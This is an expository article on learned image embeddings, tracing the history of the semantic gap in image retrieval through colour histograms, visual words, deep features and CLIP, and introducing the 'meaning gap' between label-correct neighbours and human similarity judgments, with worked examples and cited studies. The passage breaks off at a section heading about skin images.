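# The semantic gap and the meaning gap: why neighbours in a learned embedding can share a label and still not look similar to people

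## What does it mean for an embedding to call two things similar?

An embedding is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model assigns to an item, such as a photograph or a word, so that a computer can compare items by distance. Search engines, recommendation services and many methods for explaining a model's predictions treat two items as similar when their embeddings are close together, but people often judge similarity differently. Early image search compared colours and textures, which had little to do with what a picture showed, and researchers called this mismatch the semantic gap. Networks that learn to predict labels narrowed it but left a less obvious mismatch, the meaning gap, in which the items nearest to a query have the right label but don't look much like it to a person.

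In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to separate butterflies from moths, using 200 photographs of four species. It labelled 97.5% of the test photographs correctly. One way to support such a prediction is to show the user its nearest neighbour, the stored photograph whose embedding is closest to that of the new one. In the case they illustrate, the nearest neighbour looks unlike the new photograph, even though the collection contains another that looks much more like it. An accurate classifier can therefore offer users poor evidence for its predictions.

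### Distance between embeddings

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers. The embedding is usually the list produced just before the final step, where the network picks a class. The butterfly network had versions with 50 and 512 numbers per photograph, while *Towards Universal Image Embeddings* (2023), a benchmark for image retrieval, uses 64. A single number in the list need not mean anything to a person, and only the positions of items relative to each other matter.

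Two formulas do most of the work. For embeddings $a$ and $b$ with $m$ numbers each, the Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_{i} a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i} a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i} b_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some systems first rescale every embedding to length 1, as *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) does. The squared Euclidean distance is then $d^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$, so distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours in the same order. Without rescaling, the two rankings can differ.

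Similarity also depends on where in the system we measure it. In their survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) point out that distances between raw inputs, such as pixels, describe the data but reveal little about the model. Many recent methods therefore measure distance inside the network.

### Predicting by vote

Neighbours can also make the prediction. The k-nearest-neighbour method finds the $k$ stored items closest to a query and predicts whichever label most of them carry. Suppose a model produces only two numbers per photograph, and a new photograph lands at (2, 2). Five labelled photographs are in store:

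| Stored photograph | Embedding | Label | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 2) | moth | 1.00 | 0.981 |
| Q | (1, 1) | butterfly | 1.41 | 1.000 |
| R | (2, 4) | butterfly | 2.00 | 0.949 |
| S | (5, 2) | moth | 3.00 | 0.919 |
| T | (5, 6) | moth | 5.00 | 0.996 |

With Euclidean distance and $k=3$, the neighbours are P, Q and R, and the prediction is "butterfly" by two votes to one. With $k=1$, only P votes, and the prediction is "moth". With $k=5$, it is "moth" again, by three votes to two. With cosine similarity and $k=3$, the neighbours are Q, T and P, and the prediction is also "moth". The photographs and their embeddings are the same in every case, but the formula determines which neighbours are nearest, and the formula and $k$ together determine the prediction.

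Users often see these neighbours directly. In image search, the neighbours are the results, and *Aligned Machine* (Li, Groos and Bent, 2026) describes embeddings as a foundation of AI search and recommendation more broadly. In medicine, *Collaborative Human-AI (CHAI)* (Codella, Lin and colleagues, 2018) presents a system that classifies photographs of skin lesions by a vote among similar past cases and shows those cases as evidence for the diagnosis.

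Explanation by example justifies a prediction by showing similar cases whose labels are known, and it works even when the prediction came from another kind of model. Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, describes the reasoning as follows: a similar case belongs to this class, so the new case probably does too. If the neighbours' labels are mixed, the user learns that the prediction is uncertain. Hüllermeier also argues, without testing it on users, that default measures such as Euclidean distance typically fail to capture meaningful similarity, and that people are unlikely to accept a similar case as an explanation if they can't see why it counts as similar.

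### Checking neighbours against labels

The cheapest check on an embedding is label agreement, the share of retrieved neighbours that carry the same class label as the query. For $n$ queries with labels $y_i$, where $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$:

$$\text{label agreement}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}\mathbf{1}[y_j=y_i]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. With $k=1$, researchers usually call this measure Recall@1. Computing it requires no new data, since a classification dataset already has labels.

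Musgrave and colleagues showed how much Recall@1 can miss. They drew three toy embeddings that all scored nearly 100% on Recall@1, although one separated the classes visibly better than another. They also considered a query with ten same-class items in the collection, where only the first of the ten results is correct. Recall@1 is 100%, but R-precision, which is computed over as many results as there are same-class items, is 10%. They recommended a related measure that also accounts for the ranking of the correct results.

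These stricter measures give higher scores to embeddings that keep classes together, but they too use only class labels. Swapping any two neighbours with the same label would leave every score unchanged. Label agreement therefore can't show how well an embedding preserves within-class structure, the differences among items that share a label.

### Asking people what is similar

The other check is holistic human similarity, meaning how alike two items seem to a person overall when no particular feature is specified. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, asked people to compare images on particular aspects, such as colour or pose, and asked about "overall" similarity separately, because two images can match on one aspect and differ on another.

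The most direct way to collect such judgments is to have people rate pairs. For *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017), online workers rated pairs of images from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). A category of 120 images contains 120 × 119 / 2 = 7,140 pairs, so ten ratings per pair across six categories came to 428,400 ratings. Averaging the ratings for each pair gives a full table of similarities, which researchers can correlate with the similarities a model computes. The weakness is that people may use the scale differently, so one person's 7 may mean the same as another person's 5.

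People can also sort items into piles instead of rating them on a scale, and two items count as similar if they share a pile. This is quicker, though *Mapping Images to Psychological Similarity Spaces Using Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as less accurate than pair ratings, and it doesn't record degrees of similarity. Codella and colleagues used groupings for the skin-lesion system. In one round, an annotator without medical expertise sorted 1,700 images into 37 groups without seeing the diagnoses. A different set of 2,600 images was sorted into groups within each diagnosis, which let the team count how many retrieved cases matched the query by this non-expert standard. However, the standard reflects the judgement of very few people, possibly only one. In a variant of sorting, people drag images around a screen until the distances between them reflect how alike they look.

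The dominant method is now the triplet judgment, in which a person says which of two items is more like a third. Liu and colleagues showed workers a reference photograph with two others below it and asked which of the two looked more similar to it. Eighty workers answered 50 questions each, which gave 4,000 triplets for the butterflies and moths. In the odd-one-out version, a person sees three items and picks the one least like the others. Each answer gives two comparisons, because the remaining pair must be more alike than either pair that includes the odd one. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) applied triplets to words, scoring language models on 2,555 of them, each judged by at least 17 people, with the majority's choice as the human answer.

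Some direct evidence suggests that people answer triplets (a reference and two candidates) more consistently than ratings. In *Learning Perceptual Kernels for Visualization Design*, Demiralp, Bernstein and Heer (2014) collected judgments of shapes, colours and sizes from 600 online workers in five formats. Triplets gave the most consistent results, but they took more time and cost more money than ratings or arrangement. In *Extracting Human Face Similarity Judgments*, Li, Malave and colleagues (2016) had 88 people judge seven faces both ways, four times over. Triplets were better for predicting a person's own later answers, but the two methods were about equal for predicting one person's answers from other people's. That comparison may be slightly unfair to ratings, since converting them into triplet form may have lost information. I read both studies as favouring triplets, though simple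 shapes and seven faces are a narrow range of things to test.

The main drawback of triplets is how many there are to judge. Seven faces make 21 pairs but 35 triplets, and the gap widens quickly as faces are added. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used an existing collection of odd-one-out answers about photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Those objects make just over a billion triplets, and the 1.46 million answers, from 5,301 workers, cover roughly one in 700 of them.

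### Scoring an embedding against people

Once the answers are in, the scoring is simple. Let $T$ be the set of triplets, each with a reference $r$, the candidate $x^+$ that people chose and the candidate $x^-$ that they passed over. Triplet accuracy is the share of triplets in which the chosen candidate also lies closer to the reference in the embedding:

$$\text{triplet accuracy}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(r,\,x^+,\,x^-)\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[d(r,x^+)<d(r,x^-)\big]$$

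For odd-one-out questions, Muttenthaler and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of all three pairs, took the highest as the matching pair and checked whether the remaining item was the one the person had picked. Guessing scores 33% on these questions and 50% on two-choice questions, so a result of 55% is well above chance on the former but only slightly above it on the latter. A score of 100% isn't always possible, because people give different answers to the same triplet. Triplet accuracy is one measure of representational alignment, the degree to which a model's similarities match those of people.

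Four invented butterflies show how far apart the two checks can drift. A and B have orange wings, C and D have brown wings, and people judge butterflies of the same colour to be more alike. All the moths lie far away, around (20, 20). Here are two possible embeddings:

| | Wings | Embedding 1 | Embedding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | orange | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | orange | (0, 2) | (1, 0) |
| C | brown | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
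| D | brown | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Label agreement | | 100% | 100% |
| Triplet accuracy | | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Each butterfly is the reference in two questions that compare its colour-mate with a butterfly of the other colour, which makes eight questions. In embedding 1, A lies 1 away from brown C, 2 away from orange B and 2.24 away from brown D, so it fails "B or C?" and passes "B or D?". The other three butterflies follow the same pattern, so embedding 1 passes four of the eight questions, the score expected from guessing. Embedding 2 swaps the positions of B and C and passes all eight. Label agreement is perfect in both embeddings, whether measured with one neighbour or three, because every neighbour is a butterfly. Checking only the labels would therefore give no reason to prefer embedding 2. But if A's nearest neighbour were used to explain why the system labels A a butterfly, embedding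 1 would give a brown butterfly and embedding 2 an orange one.

Liu and colleagues' network falls between these extremes. Its embeddings matched people's choices on 61.0% of test triplets in the 50-number version and 63.1% in the 512-number version, where guessing gives 50%. The best model in the study, which learned from people's triplet answers as well as from labels, reached 76.2%. On chest X-rays, a network that identified pneumonia with 97.3% accuracy matched people on only 57.1% to 58.8% of triplets. The high figures are for the networks' own predictions, not for label agreement among neighbours. To justify a prediction, the team retrieved a neighbour only from training images with the predicted label, so the neighbour's label always matched the prediction. The triplet figures may slightly overstate how well the networks capture likeness within a class, because the two candidates sometimes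 came from different classes. A network that has learned to separate the classes could get some of those questions right without preserving any likeness within a class.

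## What was the semantic gap, and how far did deep learning close it?

The networks that sorted butterflies and chest X-rays almost always found the right label, but they were less reliable at placing similar pictures close together. Early image search could not reliably match even the label, so a search with a photograph of a horse might not return other horses.

Content-based image retrieval means searching with the picture itself instead of with words attached to it. Usually the user supplies an example, and the system computes its features and returns the stored pictures with the closest features. The field grew quickly after the US National Science Foundation held a workshop on it in February 1992. The web soon gave ordinary users access to far more pictures.

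### Searching by colour and texture

*QBIC project* (Niblack, Barber and colleagues, 1993) presented an IBM system that searched image collections by colour, texture and shape. A later paper, *The Query By Image Content (QBIC) System* (Ashley, Flickner and colleagues), gives a sample query: pictures with a green background and a round red object in the upper left. The user picked red from a colour wheel and a texture from a palette. A red ball on a lawn, an apple in a tree and a road sign in front of a hedge all fit that query, and nothing in it separates them.

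Texture here meant the visual grain of a surface, such as brick or woven cloth, which systems summarised with statistics about neighbouring pixels. *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years* (Smeulders, Worring and colleagues, 2000), a review of 200 works, reported that texture search was useful for satellite images and scanned documents. But most texture measures did not correspond to anything a user would put into words.

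Colour was the more popular feature, and the standard tool was the colour histogram. Swain and Ballard (1991), in *Color Indexing*, divided the range of possible colours into bins and counted how many pixels of an image fell into each. To compare a new image $I$ with a stored one $M$, they added up the overlap in every bin:

$$H(I,M)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min(I_j,M_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}M_j}$$

The top line is the number of pixels in the stored picture that have a partner of the same colour in the new one. The score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that a user searches with a photograph of a brown horse in a green field under a blue sky, that every picture has 100 pixels, and that the system distinguishes four colours:

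| Picture | Green | Blue | Brown | White | Match with the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query: brown horse in a field | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | |
| Brown shed in a field | 48 | 30 | 22 | 0 | 0.98 |
| White horse in a field | 55 | 25 | 0 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Brown horse in snow | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0.30 |

The shed scores (48 + 30 + 20 + 0) / 100 = 0.98 and ranks first, ahead of both horses. More bins would help only if the shed and the horse were different browns. The histogram also ignores position, so a random scramble of the query's pixels would score 1.00.

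Swain and Ballard still got good results because their task was different. They wanted a robot to recognise particular objects it handles often. When they matched 32 images against 66 stored objects, the right object came first in 29 cases and second in the other three. They pointed out that looking for red and white may be a good way to find your own coffee cup, even though it is a poor description of coffee cups in general. The difference between finding the same object and finding the same kind of object recurs throughout the history of the field.

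Image features became less reliable at telling pictures apart as collections grew. Smeulders and colleagues cite experiments in which a histogram with 64 bins could distinguish at most about 25,000 images. Another team reached 250,000 by counting several features jointly. The essay *Limitations of Content-based Image Retrieval* explains that many different pictures reduce to the same features, so unrelated pictures are more likely to match in a larger collection. Good results on a few thousand test images therefore may not hold for a larger collection.

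### The definition of 2000

The standard definition of the semantic gap comes from the review by Smeulders and colleagues, who described it as a "lack of coincidence" between what a computer can extract from visual data and what the same data mean to a user "in a given situation". The gap therefore depends on the person and the purpose as well as on the algorithm. They blamed most of the disappointment with early systems on a failure to recognise this.

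The semantic gap is easy to cross for some searches. To find a sunset, it may be enough to look for a large orange disc near the middle of the picture. Finding a lamp is much harder because lamps come in so many designs, although the two requests seem alike to people outside the field.

Smeulders and colleagues explained such differences with a scale that runs from narrow to broad domains. In a narrow domain, pictures vary in limited and predictable ways. Their example is a set of faces photographed from the front against a clear background. Photographs of the same faces in a crowd would be a broader domain, because lighting, viewpoint and obstructions would vary. In a broad domain, the variation is unlimited and unpredictable even among pictures with the same meaning, and the broadest example they knew was the web. The gap is usually smaller in narrower domains, since designers can build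 in knowledge about the subject.

The review distinguishes the semantic gap from the sensory gap, which is the difference between an object in the world and what a recording of it preserves. For instance, two different solid objects can produce identical photographs. Even a system that interpreted pictures perfectly would face the sensory gap, because it could not recover what the camera never captured. Smeulders and colleagues also asked the field to pay more attention to similarity as people judge it, and they expected machine learning to be unavoidable.

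### From pixels to meaning in steps

A single gap is hard to measure, and a team at the universities of Southampton and Brighton divided it into stages. In 2006, Hare, Lewis and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, arranged the ways of representing a picture from lowest to highest:

| Level | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw media | The pixels | An image file |
| Descriptors | Numbers computed from the pixels | A colour histogram |
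| Objects | Groups of descriptors that belong together | A wolf-shaped region |
| Labels | Names for the objects | "wolf", "road", "snow" |
| Full semantics | Relations, setting and significance | A wolf on a road in Yosemite National Park on 24 January 2004 |

Hare and colleagues identified two large parts of the semantic gap, one between descriptors and labels and the other between labels and full semantics. A system that crosses only the first might find people and buildings in a photograph but not represent that the picture shows a demonstration involving police and students. In rare cases a system can cross both, as when a robot identifies parts on a conveyor belt and the name of the part is all the meaning anyone needs.

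The researchers observed that most work on the semantic gap tried to get from descriptors to labels, while users usually phrased their requests in terms of full semantics. Methods that are claimed to have closed the gap usually address only one part of it.

### What people ask picture libraries for

The same group collected real requests to find out how much of the demand went beyond labels. *The Reality of the Semantic Gap in Image Retrieval* (Enser, Sandom and colleagues, 2006) reports on 492 requests to 17 collections, including the BBC's archive, the Wellcome medical picture library and the Kennel Club. The requests had led to 1,058 images.

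Of the requests, 111 (23%) named a unique person, building or other object. Another 89 (18%) asked for a fairly specific kind of thing, such as a guide dog. Only 23 (5%) included the kind of basic category that automatic labelling could then supply, such as a building or a tree. A request could fall into several categories. Just six requests, about 1%, came with an example picture, although searching by example was the most popular approach in research. People asked for Roger Bannister breaking the tape, depictions of happiness, and George V's coronation without the procession or any royals.

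*Facing the reality of semantic image retrieval* (Enser, Sandom and colleagues, 2007), the fuller account of the survey, concluded that the techniques of the time could interpret only visible features, and only at the most generic level. Requests often depended on a date, a place, an abstract idea or the significance of an event, none of which had to be visible in the picture.

*Surveying the Reality of Semantic Image Retrieval* (Enser, Sandom and Lewis, 2005) describes two requests for images. One client wanted a photograph of a 1950s fridge. The library supplied a picture titled "Roomy Fridge" and dated "circa 1952", so the written record was enough to identify a match. Another client wanted illustrations of how long periods in zero gravity weaken the heart. The image supplied was a cut-away drawing of a heart with a blocked nerve pathway. Its record mentioned neither space nor gravity,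 so somebody with medical knowledge had to make the connection.

Museum cataloguers' keywords show the same pattern. In *Semantic Facets*, Hare, Lewis and colleagues (2007) sorted the keywords for nearly 17,000 images from the Victoria and Albert Museum in London. Only 134 keywords, about 1% of the vocabulary, named basic categories of object, while 1,246 (10%) named related ideas not visible in the image. For example, a photograph of the Great Bed of Ware, an empty four-poster, has the keywords "Ben Jonson" and "Twelfth Night".

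The survey covers managed collections, where staff answer written questions, which probably explains part of the shortage of example pictures. People browsing the web for ideas might search quite differently. But the figures show that, for these professional and research users, a machine that named every object in every picture would have left much of the work undone.

Detailed archive entries were expensive to write, at 50 to 100 US dollars per image according to the 2006 report. The Kennel Club had described only 3,000 of its roughly 60,000 images, and it expected 4,000 to 8,000 new ones after each annual Crufts dog show.

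### Repairs before deep learning

Relevance feedback was an early attempt to use the searcher's knowledge. The system shows some results, the user marks them as right or wrong, and the system adjusts its query or its feature weights and searches again. In the colour example, suppose the user marks both horses as right and the shed as wrong. The only colours the two horse pictures share are blue and white, so the system would give those colours more weight and might next return ski slopes. Feedback can change each feature's weight, but it can't add the information about horses that the four colour counts lack.

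Better descriptors were another route. *Content-based Image Retrieval and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era* (Barz and Denzler, 2020) traces the main line of work to 2003, when Sivic and Zisserman borrowed a method from text search to find a given object in videos. Their system picked out distinctive points in each image, described the small patch around each point with a list of numbers, and grouped similar patches into clusters, each of which became a "visual word". An image could then be treated like a document, as a count of its visual words.

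As in text search, rare visual words count for more. A common weighting multiplies a word's frequency in the image by $\ln(N/n_i)$, where $N$ is the number of images and $n_i$ the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 images, a word that occurs in 10 of them gets a factor of 4.6, and one that occurs in 900 gets 0.1. The system then compares images by the cosine similarity of their weighted frequencies. Finally, it can check whether the matching patches have the same layout in both images.

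A visual word is a cluster of image patches that look alike, such as the corners of a certain kind of window, and has no meaning in the ordinary sense. Two photographs of one building share many visual words, so the method can find the building again even from a somewhat different angle, but two chairs of different design may share few. Later refinements preserved more detail by recording how far each patch lay from the centre of its cluster, but they still worked by matching patches.

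Automatic annotation addressed labels more directly. Researchers trained models on pictures with keywords so that the models could assign keywords to new pictures. Confusing closely related terms harmed retrieval, since a system that labelled a horse "foal" would miss it in a search for "horse". The Southampton team avoided this by placing keywords and images in one shared space, where "horse" and "foal" lie close together and a search for either finds both. A popular test for such systems used 4,500 training images and 500 test images. Another group had shown that colour over the whole image was enough to annotate that set remarkably well, which makes it a weak test of whether a system had gone beyond descriptors.

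A more flexible idea was to learn the similarity formula itself. In a bilinear similarity, a table of weights $W$ sets how much feature $i$ in the query and feature $j$ in the stored picture contribute together:

$$S(q,p)=q^{\top}Wp=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}W_{ij}\,q_i\,p_j$$

With the colour shares from the table above, such as 0.5 for green, the shed scores 0.374 and the white horse 0.350 if $W$ counts only matches within a colour, each with weight 1. If a further weight of 1 lets brown in the query match white in the stored picture, the white horse rises to 0.390 and ranks first. A white shed with the same colour shares as the white horse would also score 0.390. Learning can find useful combinations of features, but it can use only the information the features record.

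OASIS, which Chechik and colleagues published in 2010, learned such a table at large scale. Barz and Denzler report that the Google team trained it on over two million images, gathered with about 150,000 search queries from real users. Click statistics indicated which images were relevant. Training used a triplet loss, which penalises the model when an irrelevant image scores too close to a relevant one. The data were never public, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison.

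### The intention gap

Image search can fail even when the computer interprets the pictures correctly, because an example image expresses only loosely what the user wants. Researchers call this mismatch the intention gap. It is separate from the semantic gap, which lies between a picture and its meaning.

Barz and Denzler illustrate the difficulty with a painting by Georg Achen of a woman at a window in Liselund Castle. A person who submits it as a search query might want other paintings by Achen, other women at windows, images of daydreaming or anything melancholy. Even a system that understood the painting perfectly would have to guess which. The Southampton team noted that the word "similar" is ambiguous in the same way, since it might refer to colours, subject, season or mood.

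This gives relevance feedback a second purpose, which is to show which of several interpretations the user intended, even where it can't supply missing features. Several example images that share the desired quality do the same. The ambiguity also affects anyone who collects similarity judgments from people.

### Features from a trained network

Hand-designed patch descriptors dominated the field for more than a decade. In 2014 two teams, Babenko et al. and Razavian et al., independently tried a much simpler method. Both started with a convolutional neural network, which scans an image with small learned filters. The network had already been trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They ran new images through it and used the output of a later layer as the embedding. Babenko's team called these embeddings neural codes.

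The method worked surprisingly well, given that it took almost no engineering and the network had not been trained for retrieval. It also changed what it meant for two images to be close. Deep learning narrowed the semantic gap in the sense that training a network to give a brown horse and a white horse the same label tends to give them similar codes, far from the shed's.

For finding a particular building, the advantage was less clear. A year later, Babenko and Lempitsky did better by using a layer that still recorded where in the image each feature came from and adding up the features over all locations, and others worked on different ways of combining the features. According to Barz and Denzler, the best hand-designed descriptor could still compete with all these ready-made network features on landmark tests.

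Deep learning clearly outperformed earlier methods once researchers trained networks specifically for retrieval. Gordo and colleagues used a curated set of famous landmarks and a triplet loss, so that two photographs of one landmark ended up closer together than photographs of different landmarks. Radenović and colleagues got better results with a contrastive loss, which needs only pairs. It pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs at least a set distance apart.

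Radenović's team also removed the need for human labels. They grouped images by their visual words and reconstructed a three-dimensional model of each landmark from its group. A computer could then use the models to work out which photographs showed the same part of a building. Two views of opposite sides of one cathedral could serve as a non-matching pair, even though most people would say they show the same thing. Later methods trained networks to improve the ranking of the whole result list directly.

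The training data were images of landmarks. The first large training set had over 200,000 images, and the Google-Landmarks set of 2017 had more than a million, covering 12,894 places. The networks therefore learned to measure similarity by whatever helps to identify a building.

### Did the gap close or grow?

Barz and Denzler tested whether the progress on landmarks carried over to search in general by running milestone methods from the neural-network period on two collections. Revisited Oxford is a harder edition of an established set of photographs of Oxford buildings, and a correct result must show the building in the query. MIRFLICKR-25K contains 25,000 Flickr photographs, which people have tagged with any of 25 concepts such as "sky", "lake", "sunset" and "portrait". Barz and Denzler used the 3,054 photographs with only one concept as queries, so that it was clear what each query stood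 for, and counted a result as correct if it shared that concept.

They scored both tests with mean average precision. For each query, they calculated the share of correct results down to each rank where a correct result appeared, then averaged those shares. If a collection holds two correct images and they appear at ranks 1 and 3, the score for that query is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. The final figure is the mean over all queries.

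On the Oxford buildings, scores rose steadily from one method to the next. On the 25 concepts they fell slightly, and the more advanced methods often did worse than simpler ones. Barz and Denzler explained that researchers had tuned the features towards fine visual detail, which is useful for identifying a building but not much use for recognising a lake. They concluded that "the semantic gap has rather become larger than smaller".

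That conclusion seems to contradict the claim that deep learning narrowed the gap, but the two compare different things:

| | Deep learning narrowed the gap | The gap grew |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods | Colour, texture and visual words | Features from networks trained to classify |
| Later methods | Networks trained to classify | Networks trained on landmarks |
| Correct result | An image with the same class label | An image that shares one of 25 concepts |

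Barz and Denzler's comparison started with neural networks and included no colour histograms, so it can't show whether image search as a whole was better or worse at concepts than in 2000. It does show that training for one kind of similarity can slightly reduce performance on another. The slight fall comes from a single collection with 25 tags, and every method tested had been developed for finding the same object again, so "grew" is a strong word for the change in the semantic gap. A fairer reading is that work on landmark search did not improve search by concept.

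There is a strong case that deep learning narrowed the semantic gap as far as labels go. In 2000, Smeulders and colleagues described recognizing objects in general photographs as an unsolved problem. Networks now sort photographs into a thousand everyday classes far more accurately than hand-designed features ever did. In the Southampton scheme, they have closed most of the gap between descriptors and labels, at least for classes with plenty of training examples. MIRFLICKR-25K covers the same part of the gap, since its concepts are also labels. Neither side of the dispute measured the gap between labels and full semantics, where most of the picture-library requests fell.

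Barz and Denzler saw the lack of a good test as the main obstacle. Landmark search had shared benchmarks and improved year by year, but work on semantic search varied in its data, its scoring and even its definition of the task, so nobody could compare the results properly. Barz and Denzler proposed a benchmark that would grade relevance by degree instead of marking results right or wrong, ideally using ratings by real users, with separate criteria for subject, style, mood and action.

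### Similarity from a family tree of classes

Under ordinary labels, a beagle and a lorry are equally wrong results for a poodle search, though the person searching would prefer the beagle. One remedy is a class taxonomy, a tree of "is a" relations such as "a poodle is a dog" and "a dog is an animal". WordNet, a large database of English words, provides one.

A simple way to turn the tree into a similarity is to find the lowest category that contains both classes, divide its height by the height of the tree, and subtract the result from 1. For example, a tree might have breeds and lorry models at height 0, dogs, cats and lorries at height 1, animals and vehicles at height 2, and all things at height 3. The lowest category containing both a poodle and a beagle is "dog", so their similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. For a poodle and a Siamese cat it is "animal", which gives 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. A poodle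 and a lorry share only the top category, so their similarity is 0.

Several teams built this knowledge into image search. Deng and colleagues derived a bilinear similarity from the ImageNet taxonomy and applied it to a classifier's predicted class probabilities. In an earlier paper of theirs, Barz and Denzler gave every class a fixed position so that the cosine similarity of two classes equals their similarity in the tree, then trained a network to map images to those positions. Both teams measured performance with hierarchical precision, which gives partial credit for results from related classes.

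A taxonomy improves on plain labels, but its groupings can differ from visual similarity. Barz and Denzler note that people and apes look alike, though most of us regard them as very different in meaning, while a caterpillar and a butterfly look different but belong together. A taxonomy also gives any two images in the same lowest-level class, such as two poodles, a similarity of 1 whether or not they look alike. A system could therefore score perfectly on hierarchical precision with no useful structure within classes.

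Yang and colleagues did address that level. Their method ranks images by class similarity first, then orders those within a class by how much they look like the query. However, they scored the results only on whether the class was right, so they did not test the ordering within a class.

### Image-text embeddings and shared concepts

Captions carry more meaning than class labels. "A woman looks out of a window" describes a person, an object and the relation between them. Image-text models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learn from very large numbers of captioned pictures. Training moves each picture's embedding closer to the embedding of its own caption and further from those of other pictures' captions. Two photographs of scenes that look different can therefore end up close together if people describe them in similar words.

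This gives a network some of the information it needs to get from labels to full semantics, but it also makes the result depend on what people bother to write down. Barz and Denzler remarked that text around an image tends to supply what the viewer can't see, such as the name of the painter, and to leave out what is obvious at a glance. An embedding trained on captions may well be weak on the details they omit, which are often what makes two pictures look alike.

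Some recent work looks for several meanings among the neighbours of one image. In *Concept Retrieval*, Nizan, Shrout and Tal (2025) observe that each neighbour of a query tends to share something with it, but not all share the same thing. For a picture of an astronaut, their system returns separate sets of images that they interpret as astronauts near a planet, journeys of exploration, sunsets, heroic figures in otherworldly settings, and cartoons of astronauts.

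The method needs no training beyond the embedding. It first collects a large group of images near the query. It then looks for a member of that group, the surrogate, whose similarities to the other members fall into two distinct clumps, one high and one low. The images in the high clump presumably share a concept with the surrogate, and the system keeps only surrogates whose high clump includes the query. Next it finds the main directions $W$ in which the images of that clump vary and projects the query's embedding $e$ onto them:

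$$e_c = e\,W W^{\top}$$

The images closest to $e_c$ form the result set for that concept. To find another concept, the system removes the same component from the embeddings that best match the first concept, replacing each $e_i$ with $e_i - e_i W W^{\top}$, and starts again. For example, if an embedding has two numbers, one for "astronaut" and one for "sunset", an image at (2, 1) has mostly astronaut images as neighbours. Removing the astronaut component moves the image to (0, 1), and its neighbours become sunset images.

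Nizan and colleagues compared the method with ordinary nearest-neighbour search and with k-means, a standard way of dividing points into clusters, on a large collection of web images chosen for their visual appeal:

| Method | Relevance to the query | Consistency within a set | Variety within a set | Difference between sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept retrieval | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
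| k-means clusters | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.01 |

The new method's sets were somewhat less relevant but differed more from one another. The difference score is half of one minus the cosine similarity, so 0.15 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.70 between sets and 0.01 to about 0.98. Nearest-neighbour search was bound to score low on difference, because its three sets were 60 consecutive results cut into three. All four scores come from the same kind of embedding that the method searches, so they don't measure whether people see the concepts.

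The team asked 32 participants to look at 21 result sets from seven query images. Participants first saw a set on its own, and 95% recognised a common concept and described it in a few words. They then saw the query image, and 79% found their concept in it, 62% fully and 17% partly. When shown a random image instead, 33% still found their concept, as did 41% when shown an image matched on the objects in it. The difference between 79% and 41% is good evidence that people recognised something beyond a list of objects. However, the study used only seven query images, and some of the concepts must have been rather loose if a third of people could find theirs in a random image.

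The sets were worse with an older CLIP model and with DINO, which learns from images alone, than with the strong image-text model used for the main results. Users cannot control which concepts the method extracts, so it offers several guesses at what they want and lets them choose. Participants judged whether pictures shared an idea, which two pictures can do without looking alike. They were not asked which result looked most like the query.

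## What is the meaning gap, and what did the experiments that named it find?

In 2018 two papers from IBM Research described neighbours that have the right label but look wrong to people, each under a different name.

### From "user-gap" to "meaning gap"

In their paper on CHAI, the system that classifies skin lesions by a vote among similar cases, Codella and colleagues wrote of a "user-gap". They argued that deep networks had reduced the semantic gap, but that an embedding trained on diagnoses need not agree with a person's sense of which lesions are alike. Codella, Hind and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Meaningful Explanations*, called the same mismatch the "meaning gap". Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, a shorter workshop version, repeated the passage word for word. It makes three claims:

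- **Labels:** Systems have become good at returning neighbours with the same label as the query.
- **Similarity:** Those neighbours do not necessarily agree with any holistic human measure of similarity.
- **Trust:** As a result, users are "not necessarily inclined to trust system predictions".

The researchers cited no study for the claims about similarity and trust. The claim that neighbours don't "necessarily" match human similarity is also worded so cautiously that it is hard to refute, since one odd-looking neighbour is enough to support it. It is more useful to ask how often neighbours fail to match human similarity, and by how much.

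Smeulders and colleagues defined the semantic gap in 2000 broadly enough to include a neighbour that looks irrelevant to a doctor, so "meaning gap" would hardly be necessary under their definition. The IBM researchers used "semantic gap" more narrowly, for neighbours that don't help to predict the label. Skin-image search had already measured success by label. *Definition of an automated Content-Based Image Retrieval (CBIR) system* (2009) counted a result as relevant if it belonged to the same diagnostic group as the query, atypical or benign.

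### The skin images and the groups

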